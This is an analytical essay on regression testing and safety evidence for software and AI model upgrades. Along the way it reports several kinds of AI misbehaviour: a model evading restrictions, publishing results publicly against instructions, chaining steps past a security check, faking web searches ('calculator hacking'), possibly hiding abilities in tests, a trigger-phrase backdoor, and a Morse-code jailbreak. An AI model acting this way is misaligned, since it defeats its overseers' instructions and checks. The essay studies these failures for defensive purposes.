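Figures on faults introduced by upgrades are scarce. Crameri, Knežević and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Staged Deployment in Mirage, an Integrated Software Upgrade Testing and Distribution System* that there were many anecdotes about upgrade problems but little detailed data. Sheehy and Reed, drawing on experience rather than a count, write that changes made by operators triggered, at least in part, most of the major outages the two had seen over three decades.

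One of the few counts of bugs caused by upgrades comes from Rekha Bachwani's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University (2012), which Chris Hobbs, a software safety specialist, summarised in Electronic Design's *Stabilize Software Upgrades in Critical Systems* (2014). She examined 97 genuine bugs across five releases of one program. The upgrade caused 40 of them (41%), and 34 of those 40 depended on the user's environment, such as the exact version of the operating system. Hobbs calls the program OpenSSL, but it was probably OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers. The release numbers he lists, such as 4.3p2, belong to OpenSSH, and Bachwani, Crameri and colleagues (2014) tested their upgrade-warning system on it.

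These figures describe bugs, so they do not measure what share of upgrades fail. But they show how often one of the conditions for safe test selection does not hold. Tests can all pass on the developer's machine while the same code fails on a customer's machine with a different library. Bachwani and colleagues therefore used data from people who had already upgraded to estimate whether the upgrade would fail for the next user.

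All the bugs Bachwani counted made the program unavailable rather than silently wrong. Hobbs infers that major upgrades rarely make a critical system give wrong results, and he finds this reassuring because a system that won't start is usually harmless. He concedes that people may not notice small errors. The Patriot battery at Dhahran seemed to be working normally while its timing error grew, and a count of bug reports would probably miss such a fault until it did damage.

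Some faults appear only while an upgrade is in progress. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 123 of these faults, in eight widely used programs that run across many computers, in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*. In about two thirds of the cases, the old or new version misinterpreted stored files or network messages from the other. In one case, the old version of the cluster manager Mesos saved its state without an identification number, and the new version was written as if every saved file had one, so the upgrade crashed every worker machine. Returning to the old version doesn't always fix the problem, because the upgrade may already have corrupted the stored data.

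Standard tests run one version at a time, so they missed most of the upgrade failures that Zhang and colleagues studied. Developers caught only 37% before release. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 80% would have appeared if developers had run two consecutive versions together or one after the other, and that more than 70% needed no new test inputs. When they ran existing tests in this way on four of the systems, they found 20 previously unknown failures. Upgrade failures are rare (7 of 198 in an earlier random sample of failures), but two thirds of those they studied affected all or most users, compared with about a quarter of failures in general.

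### Why selection fails for neural networks

Test selection saves work because each test runs only part of a program. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, uses nearly all of its millions or billions of weights on nearly every input, and retraining usually changes every weight. If engineers treated the weights as code, every test would reach changed code, and safe selection would keep the whole test suite.

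Engineers also cannot tell from a model's weights how its behavior has changed. In the bicycle's program, they can see that a new limit in step C affects speeds between 25 and 35 km/h. But if a billion weights each shift slightly, they cannot see from the numbers whether the model has become worse at arithmetic or more willing to give dangerous advice.

The ordinary software around the model still has steps and branches. If a developer changes only the code that lets a model send email, for example, the tests that never send email may still be valid. But changing the model's standing instructions can affect every answer, because the model processes them with every request.

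Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same version can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Running a test once before and once after an upgrade therefore gives weak evidence about whether the upgrade changed the model's behavior.

### What engineers can prove about a retrained network

For small networks, engineers can prove some properties for a whole range of inputs and reuse part of the work after the weights change. For example, retraining might change a tiny network from y = 2a − b to y = 2.1a − 1.1b, where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The old output lies between −1 and 2 and the new one between −1.1 and 2.1, so from these ranges alone the two outputs could differ by as much as 3.1. But subtracting the formulas gives 0.1a − 0.1b, which always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. *ReluDiff* (2020), by Paulsen, Wang and Wang, applies this idea to larger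 networks by tracking the difference between two versions through each layer.

Real networks are harder to verify because their neurons switch on and off. Within one pattern of switches, the network is a simple formula like the one above, but each extra neuron can double the number of patterns. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns. Verification programs rule out most of them in large groups and split the rest into cases. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), reused the case splits from the old network's proof as a starting point for verifying the new network. This made verification about 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

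These speed gains do not change what can be proved. Such proofs work for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, and for some larger image classifiers if the property concerns tiny changes to a single picture. Current language models have billions of weights, too many for such proofs. The property must also be written as a formula, such as "the advice is never to turn left when an aircraft is close on the left". Nobody has a formula for "does not encourage self-harm", so developers of language models have to rely on tests.

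### Comparing two versions case by case

Tests cannot prove that an upgrade introduced no regressions, so it helps to learn as much as possible from them. Developers often report one average for each version, which can hide regressions. A paired comparison can reveal them by running both versions on the same cases and counting how many improved and how many got worse.

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI model to answer customers' questions and tests an upgrade on 1,000 of them:

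| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The new version raises accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but it gets 20 questions wrong that the old version got right. If 12 of those 20 are among the test's 50 questions about doses for children, and the new version corrects none of the old version's errors on those 50, accuracy on them might fall from 48 out of 50 to 36 out of 50. Some parents would then get dangerous answers, even though most customers would get slightly better ones.

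The table can also be used to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Only the 55 questions on which the versions differ help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 20 would then occur about 6% of the time, so the overall improvement may not be real. A 12 to 0 split on the dose questions would occur only about once in 2,000 times. By this test, the evidence that answers about doses got worse is stronger than the evidence that the model improved overall.

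Testers who look at enough groups of questions can find one with alarming results by chance, so they should decide beforehand which groups matter most. They also need to know how often answers change without an upgrade. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 questions are borderline and the old version gets each of these right 80% of the time. Between two runs of the old version, we should expect 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 questions to go from right to wrong and another 16 to go from wrong to right. Twenty apparent regressions after an upgrade would therefore be hardly more than usual.

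Developers can separate regressions from noise by running every question many times on both versions. If the old version answers a question correctly in 20 of 20 runs and the new version in 3 of 20, that is a regression, even if the average score does not fall. Developers should also compare repeated runs of the old version with each other to estimate how many changes to expect from chance. Even two models trained on the same data will make somewhat different mistakes if training begins with different random weights.

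### How small a loss a test can detect

The number of test cases limits how small a change testers can detect. Suppose 10% of answers differ between the two versions, in either direction, and testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. Then the smallest difference they have an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(0.1 ÷ number of cases).

| Test cases | Smallest difference testers can reliably detect |
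|---|---|
| 250 | 5.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 percentage points |
| 4,000 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 16,000 | 0.7 percentage points |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many cases. Detecting a loss of one point would take about 7,800 cases. A small test will therefore often show no significant difference even when the new version is worse, and a team that treats this result as a pass has an incentive to run small tests.

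Rare harms are much harder to measure this way. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer to 5 in 100,000 ordinary questions and the upgrade doubles that to 10, a test of 1,000 ordinary questions will most likely produce no such answers from either version. Developers therefore also use questions chosen to provoke the harm. These questions reveal failures quickly, but they don't show how often the failures will happen in normal use.

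### Ten small losses

Even a sound comparison can mislead if the baseline changes with each release. Suppose a model answers 95% of safety questions correctly, and each update may be at most one percentage point worse than the version before it. Ten updates that each lose one point would all pass, but the tenth would answer only 85% correctly, making three times as many errors as the original model. With 1,000 questions, testers would probably miss each one-point loss anyway.

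If testers instead compare every update with the first version, the same rule stops the decline at the second update, provided the test is large enough. Even 1,000 questions would usually reveal the loss by the third update. Comparing each version with its predecessor still helps trace which update caused a fault, so developers need both baselines. They should also keep the original version in working order, not just its scores, so that they can run both versions on new questions when the old ones go stale or the graders change. Customers who rent a model may be unable to do this if the supplier replaces the model without changing its name.

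Published rates from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often four successive models produced disallowed content in real ChatGPT conversations. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-5 |
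|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 2.2 times | 3.4 times |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 times | 0.4 times |

Harassment rose by only about 13% in the last step, but it was twice as common as with GPT-5. Help with non-violent wrongdoing fell by more than 60% over the same period. OpenAI also updated its standing instructions and users' questions changed, so the models were not the only cause. In a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next.

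### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues collected these rates to check a method for predicting them, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. Its purpose is to estimate before release how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
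2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use another AI model as a grader to count each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories, including sexual content and lying about tool use. It forecast each category's rate for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The first two forecasts were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions before release, then improved the method and registered new ones after release but before looking at the results.

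The baseline for the simulation was OpenAI's standard test, a set of real prompts that had provoked bad answers in the past. This test covers only disallowed content. In 13 comparisons, the rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the standard test in 7 (54%). Three of the standard test's six misses were on extremism, where it had found no unsafe answers from any model and so could not predict a direction. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the standard test in 16.

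The simulation did less well against a simpler method, which assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore more useful for large changes, though a developer does not know before release which categories will change that much. After the researchers corrected two errors in their data, the simulation's statistical advantage over the standard test was also slight, and they do not regard it as confirmed.

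According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or as about 7. Some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The automated search in step 3 would have discovered this habit in GPT-5.1 before that model's release.

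The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its behaviour in use. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the service perfectly. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause, a difference in how they ran the model.

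Replay is also harder for models to recognise than conventional tests are. This matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass every regression test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, often because of cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

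Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because an unreleased model that can delete files or send messages during a simulation can cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers therefore had a second AI model invent the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. When the second model lacked these resources, the third chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

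The digital bank Nubank uses a similar method for its customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations revealed regressions in behaviour and failed tool calls. But Nubank substitutes an imitation for any tool that changes stored data, so the simulations do not test what happens when an agent changes a real account.

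OpenAI says that Deployment Simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and presents the method as a supplement to adversarial testing. The method replays only conversations that people had with an earlier model. If a new model can do much more, people will ask it for things that are not in those conversations, so the method is weakest when capabilities increase most. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence for such large increases.

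Some of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, so the counts would become less reliable if future models reasoned less openly. OpenAI was also testing its own models on data that others cannot see. Outsiders can replay WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, but the average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

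### Safety lost in fine-tuning

Many upgrades start from an existing model and train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. A company might do this to teach a model about its products or its writing style. Because fine-tuning can change every weight, it can also weaken behaviour unrelated to the new examples, such as refusing to help with a crime.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed much of its safety behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened it, though less. Qi, Panda and colleagues offer an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so that the model begins with a refusal and continues from there. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes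 those first words most, and once the refusal is gone, little else prevents a harmful answer. Models kept more of their safety behaviour when the researchers limited how much fine-tuning could change the first words.

Fine-tuning on new examples can also make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, and the original model gave none. The researchers chose these questions because they brought out the behaviour, so the 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Fine-tuning on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class.

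A developer who had tested only the fine-tuned model's programming would have missed this, so regression tests after fine-tuning need to include the full set of safety tests, however narrow the purpose of the fine-tuning. Even the full set may not be enough. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to other questions almost only when the phrase was present. In regression tests without the phrase, the model would have seemed as safe as the original.

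Developers' own updates can also reduce safety. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too eager to agree with users. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories when doing simulated coding work for OpenAI staff. It could measure this difference before release because it had a working earlier version and replayed the same tasks with both models.

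## Testing for capabilities the earlier tests did not measure

OpenAI could compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 because both models could do the same coding work. Testers cannot make that comparison for an ability the earlier model lacked. Suppose the pharmacy lets its AI model order stock from suppliers as well as answer questions. None of the 1,000 test questions involves an order, so the model's score would hardly change, and it would pass even if it sometimes ordered a hundred times too much of a drug.

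Testers leave out tasks that a model plainly cannot do, because running them wastes time, and the gap remains when a later version learns to do them. Even a harmless skill can matter. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that one AI system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, and that this was discovered only after its release. Testers would have had no reason to try this on a model that could not read Morse code.

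### Gains without a new training run

Most of the computation that goes into a language model goes into pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Afterwards the developer, a customer or anyone with a copy of the weights can make the model more capable at much lower cost:

- **Prompting.** The user adds a few solved examples to the request or asks the model to work step by step.
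- **Tools.** The model gets a calculator, a search engine or permission to run programs.
- **Memory.** Software stores text and shows the model the relevant passages when it needs them.
- **Scaffolding.** A program divides a task into steps, gives them to copies of the model and returns any errors so that it can try again.
- **More computation per answer.** The model reasons for longer, or writes many answers from which a checker picks the best.

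Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers, as it often can with code. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains into a common unit, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. They calculated it in four steps:

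1. Measure how well a model does on a test without the improvement.
2. Measure how well it does with the improvement.
3. Estimate how much training computation an unimproved model would need to match the second score.
4. Divide that by the computation that went into the original model.

For example, Toolformer, a small model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the tools were worth a gain of more than 20 on those tests. Some of the other estimates were:

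| Method | Example | Gain | One-off cost (share of training computation) | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 times on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 times on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Memory | Retrieving similar text | More than 43 times on one test, less on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |
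| Scaffolding | Agent that divides work among copies of itself | More than 10 times on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | Checker picks the best of 100 | More than 26 times on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and have little confidence in any single figure. A method can raise a model's score on one test as much as 20 times the training would without making the model as good overall. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also could not tell how much the methods would improve a model when combined.

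These estimates are out of date, because they describe models from the early 2020s and developers have since built some of the methods into training. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) still gave a similar rough figure, based on a review of 16 methods, of about a fivefold gain using less than 1% of the original computation. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and that it therefore needs tests it can run more often.

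Developers control only some of these gains, since a customer may write better scaffolding a month after release. Davidson and colleagues point out that few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many can afford to improve one.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to try to bring out a model's full capabilities. Without it, a capable model can look harmless. For instance, a model that refuses every question about dangerous germs scores zero on a test of that knowledge, even if it knows the answers.

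OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, calls for testing with the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and, where necessary, a variant that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also consider fine-tuning the model, because attackers could do that themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to assume that someone might steal the weights or get round the safeguards, to work on models without safety training, and to find out whether a low score was due to the model's limits or a badly designed test.

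Even thorough testing gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes a dangerous task can certainly do it, but one that fails might succeed with different prompts, better tools or more time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats a single round of elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. *The Singapore Consensus* likewise says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

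The same OpenAI document also says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, even though a high score on them does not prove that the model has it. This does not contradict the lower bound, because these tests are easier than the dangerous task. A model can pass a written exam on laboratory methods and still be unable to guide a beginner through an experiment. If it fails the exam, it probably can't do the harder task either, at least with current elicitation methods. Better methods could later make that conclusion wrong.

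Models that recognise tests may hide an ability on purpose. If elicitation cannot reveal it, OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

### When developers test again

Because a system's abilities can grow between tests, developers need a rule for when to test again. They can repeat the tests after a certain growth in training computation, after a set time, before a release, or when a result surprises them. A rule based on computation prompts new tests after a large training run, but not when the system is given a new tool. Testing at set intervals can detect gradual gains from better prompting and scaffolding, but a sudden jump may go undetected for months.

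Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, required full capability tests in two cases. The first was when a model did notably better on automated tests of risky skills than the last fully tested model. "Notably" meant an improvement equal to at least four times the effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. The second was when six months of progress in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding had accumulated. Anthropic used a time limit for this progress because it had no metric for it. Small gains counted cumulatively toward the fourfold threshold because the comparison was always with the last fully tested model, so three updates of 1.6 times each would together have crossed it (1.6³ ≈ 4.1).

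The policy changed in February 2026, and its current assessment rules have no such numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards against them. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must do the same within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself.

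Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's judgment of what is significant, whereas they could in principle have checked a fourfold rule. The new baseline can also move with every release, because the safety document that accompanies a model counts as a public analysis. On the other hand, the Risk Reports cover every publicly available model and must explain how abilities, threats and safeguards fit together, which a test score can't show. Anthropic says it gave up detailed rules because it cannot yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model has become dangerous.

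Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do in response to a test result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following its full recommendations alone while competitors go ahead, though it promises to delay under certain conditions, for example if it has a clear lead.

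OpenAI ties its tests mainly to releases:

| Policy | What starts a new assessment | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Gain equal to four times the effective compute; judgement of the responsible officer | Six months of elicitation progress |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model; significantly greater risk from an internal model | Risk Report every three to six months |
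| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release of a frontier model; a much more capable agent, even for internal use; a major change in how people can use a model; an unexpectedly large gain from a small update | None in its rules on which systems to test |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Lighter tests, at OpenAI's discretion, after an update or a suspected change in risk | Decision every six months on updating the model's safety report |

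The 2026 framework does not replace the 2025 one. OpenAI wrote it largely to show how the company meets new legal duties, including the duty to update reports on its models. OpenAI may skip a report update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. But better scaffolding can change a model's capabilities, so OpenAI would sometimes have to test the model to know whether it may skip the update. The 2025 framework has a similar weakness. Models that OpenAI derives from one it has already cleared ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have grown significantly, so OpenAI would look for growth only if someone already suspected it.

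The evidence on Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is second-hand. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve developers' published policies against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They quote Google DeepMind as saying that it may update its safety cases and safeguards if monitoring after release makes this necessary. They name Anthropic as the only developer whose policy set test intervals by both time and computation, so by their reading Google DeepMind's policy did not.

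Anthropic scored 100% for test frequency. The South Korean company Naver, which promised tests every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, scored 90%, and seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less. Scores were lower for how well developers allow for improvements made after training. Anthropic and Microsoft did best with 50% each, Microsoft because it had committed to testing again at least every six months to keep up with fine-tuning and tools. Again, seven scored 10% or less.

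Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and they acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. The passages they quote from Anthropic come from its older policy, which had the fourfold and six-month rules. The 100% score therefore applies to a version Anthropic no longer uses, and the current version would need to be scored separately.

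### How large a safety margin should be

A safety margin allows for capabilities that the tests could not show. OpenAI's simplest margin is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever the company cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but by August OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

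Developers can also set the alarm below the level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suggest such a "safety buffer", with protections that start before a model reaches the dangerous level, because later improvements may carry it the rest of the way. To size the buffer, a developer has to estimate how much the model could gain before the next test:

measured level × growth before the next test × gain from better elicitation < dangerous level

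If the developer tests again after effective compute has grown fourfold, and better elicitation could improve capabilities as much as another fivefold increase, the buffer has to be 4 × 5 = 20. The tested model should be no more capable than a model trained with a twentieth of the compute that would make a model dangerous. If better elicitation could match a 20-fold increase, the buffer has to be 80.

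This calculation gives only a rough idea of the scale of the problem, because nobody knows exactly how much computation makes a model dangerous, and the two gains may not simply multiply. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for informal forecasts of how test results would improve before the next round of testing, but described estimating these effects as "very difficult given the state of research today". It allowed the responsible officer to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold growth when a model tested just below a threshold.

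Testers also need to allow a margin for chance. If a model fails a dangerous task in 20 attempts out of 20, its true success rate could still be about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, someone else making 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to lower that upper limit to 1%.

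### A model that kept going

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a gap in the company's own tests. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods, and had already used it to disprove a well-known mathematical conjecture. Before any public release, the company gave some staff limited access to the model and monitored what it did.

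The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not covered. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when a restriction blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it published results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only internally. In another it got past a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

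Longer runs give a rare fault more chances to appear. If a model takes one unwanted action per thousand hours on average, a 100-hour run has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a one-hour test has about a 0.1% chance. The difference is larger when a model persists at a task. The model needed about an hour to find the weakness that let it reach the public website, so a half-hour test would have shown the model staying within its limits. Checks on single actions also missed the harm, because it came from the sequence of actions.

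OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. It also let users see more of what the model has done.

To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

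The account is a good example of how to repair a test suite, but OpenAI gave no rates, and nobody outside the company checked the results. The replays could only show whether the safeguards handle the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. Another failure became public that same month. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Axios reported that the breach was one reason for OpenAI's new safety measures in August. A developer that tests for hacking ability also has to keep the test from doing damage.

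### When the tests become too easy

A test suite can also fail to measure a model's capabilities because the model passes nearly all of it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, because the suite has few tasks that are long enough. In June it made three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

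An invented example shows how estimates can drift so far apart. Suppose a model completes 95% of one-hour tasks and the suite has 20 eight-hour tasks but nothing longer. To find the point where success falls to half, testers have to extend the curve beyond their data. A common assumption is that the odds of success shrink by the same factor each time the task length doubles. The estimate then depends heavily on the last few tasks:

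| Eight-hour tasks completed | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 28 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 51 hours |
| 17 of 20 | 158 hours |

Completing one more task can triple the estimated horizon. A difference of one or two tasks in 20 could easily arise by chance, so the evaluators could justifiably report only that the horizon is well above eight hours.

Testers can write longer tasks for more capable models, but people have to do those tasks first to establish how long they take. Fifty tasks of 40 hours each would need 2,000 hours of skilled work, roughly a year for one person, and developers may release a few more models in that time. Anthropic's 2025 policy shows how quickly a test can become outdated. Under that policy, showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours was enough to rule out that it could automate AI research. Once a model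 could do those tasks, the policy required tests of the full capability instead.

A test suite on which a system already scores near the maximum is still useful for detecting regressions. If the old version completes 98% of the tasks and the new one 90%, something has broken. But if the new version completes 99%, it may be slightly better or far more capable, and the suite is too easy to show which.

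## How far a safe operating record carries over to a new version

Every use of a released system adds evidence about its safety, including uses that no test suite covers, so years of operation without an accident are some reason to trust it. After an upgrade, someone has to decide how much of that record still applies.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose each use of a system has the same unknown probability p of ending in a failure, and no use affects any other. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

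(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 uses without a failure, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the failure rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record would have been at most 5%. This does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being that safe. The bound assumes that someone would have noticed a failure.

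The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used this method to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues give the figures. In 2013 the US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take five and a half years. Showing with the same confidence that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, in a record that includes some deaths, would take about 5 billion miles. By 2020 Waymo, the automated-car company, had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads. Companies typically update their cars during such testing.

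Some systems have to be far safer than a car. If a flight-control function may fail at most once in a billion hours, the rule calls for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years or a thousand aircraft about 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini published this kind of argument in 1993 in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, as did Butler and Finelli in a separate paper that year. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2000) summarises their conclusion that testing becomes very expensive and then infeasible as the failure probability to be shown gets smaller. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from other evidence, such as proofs or a simple independent safety device.

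### Counting all of the old record or none of it

Upgrades make the problem worse. Suppose the pharmacy's AI model answers 10,000 customers between upgrades, and the pharmacy discards its evidence with each upgrade. Then no version can support an upper bound on the rate of harm below about 3 in 10,000, however many years the service runs without harm. If the pharmacy upgrades twice as often, the lowest possible bound doubles to about 6 in 10,000.

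The opposite policy is to add up all the uses of all the versions, as if they were one system:

| Uses of each version | Bound if old evidence is discarded | Bound after 50 clean versions if all evidence counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 6 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 6 in 100 million |

The figures in the right-hand column are fifty times better, but they rely on the assumption that no upgrade changed the failure rate. Suppose the pharmacy's fiftieth version has a new fault that harms one customer in 5,000. On its release day, the combined record supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6 in a million, but the true rate is more than thirty times higher.

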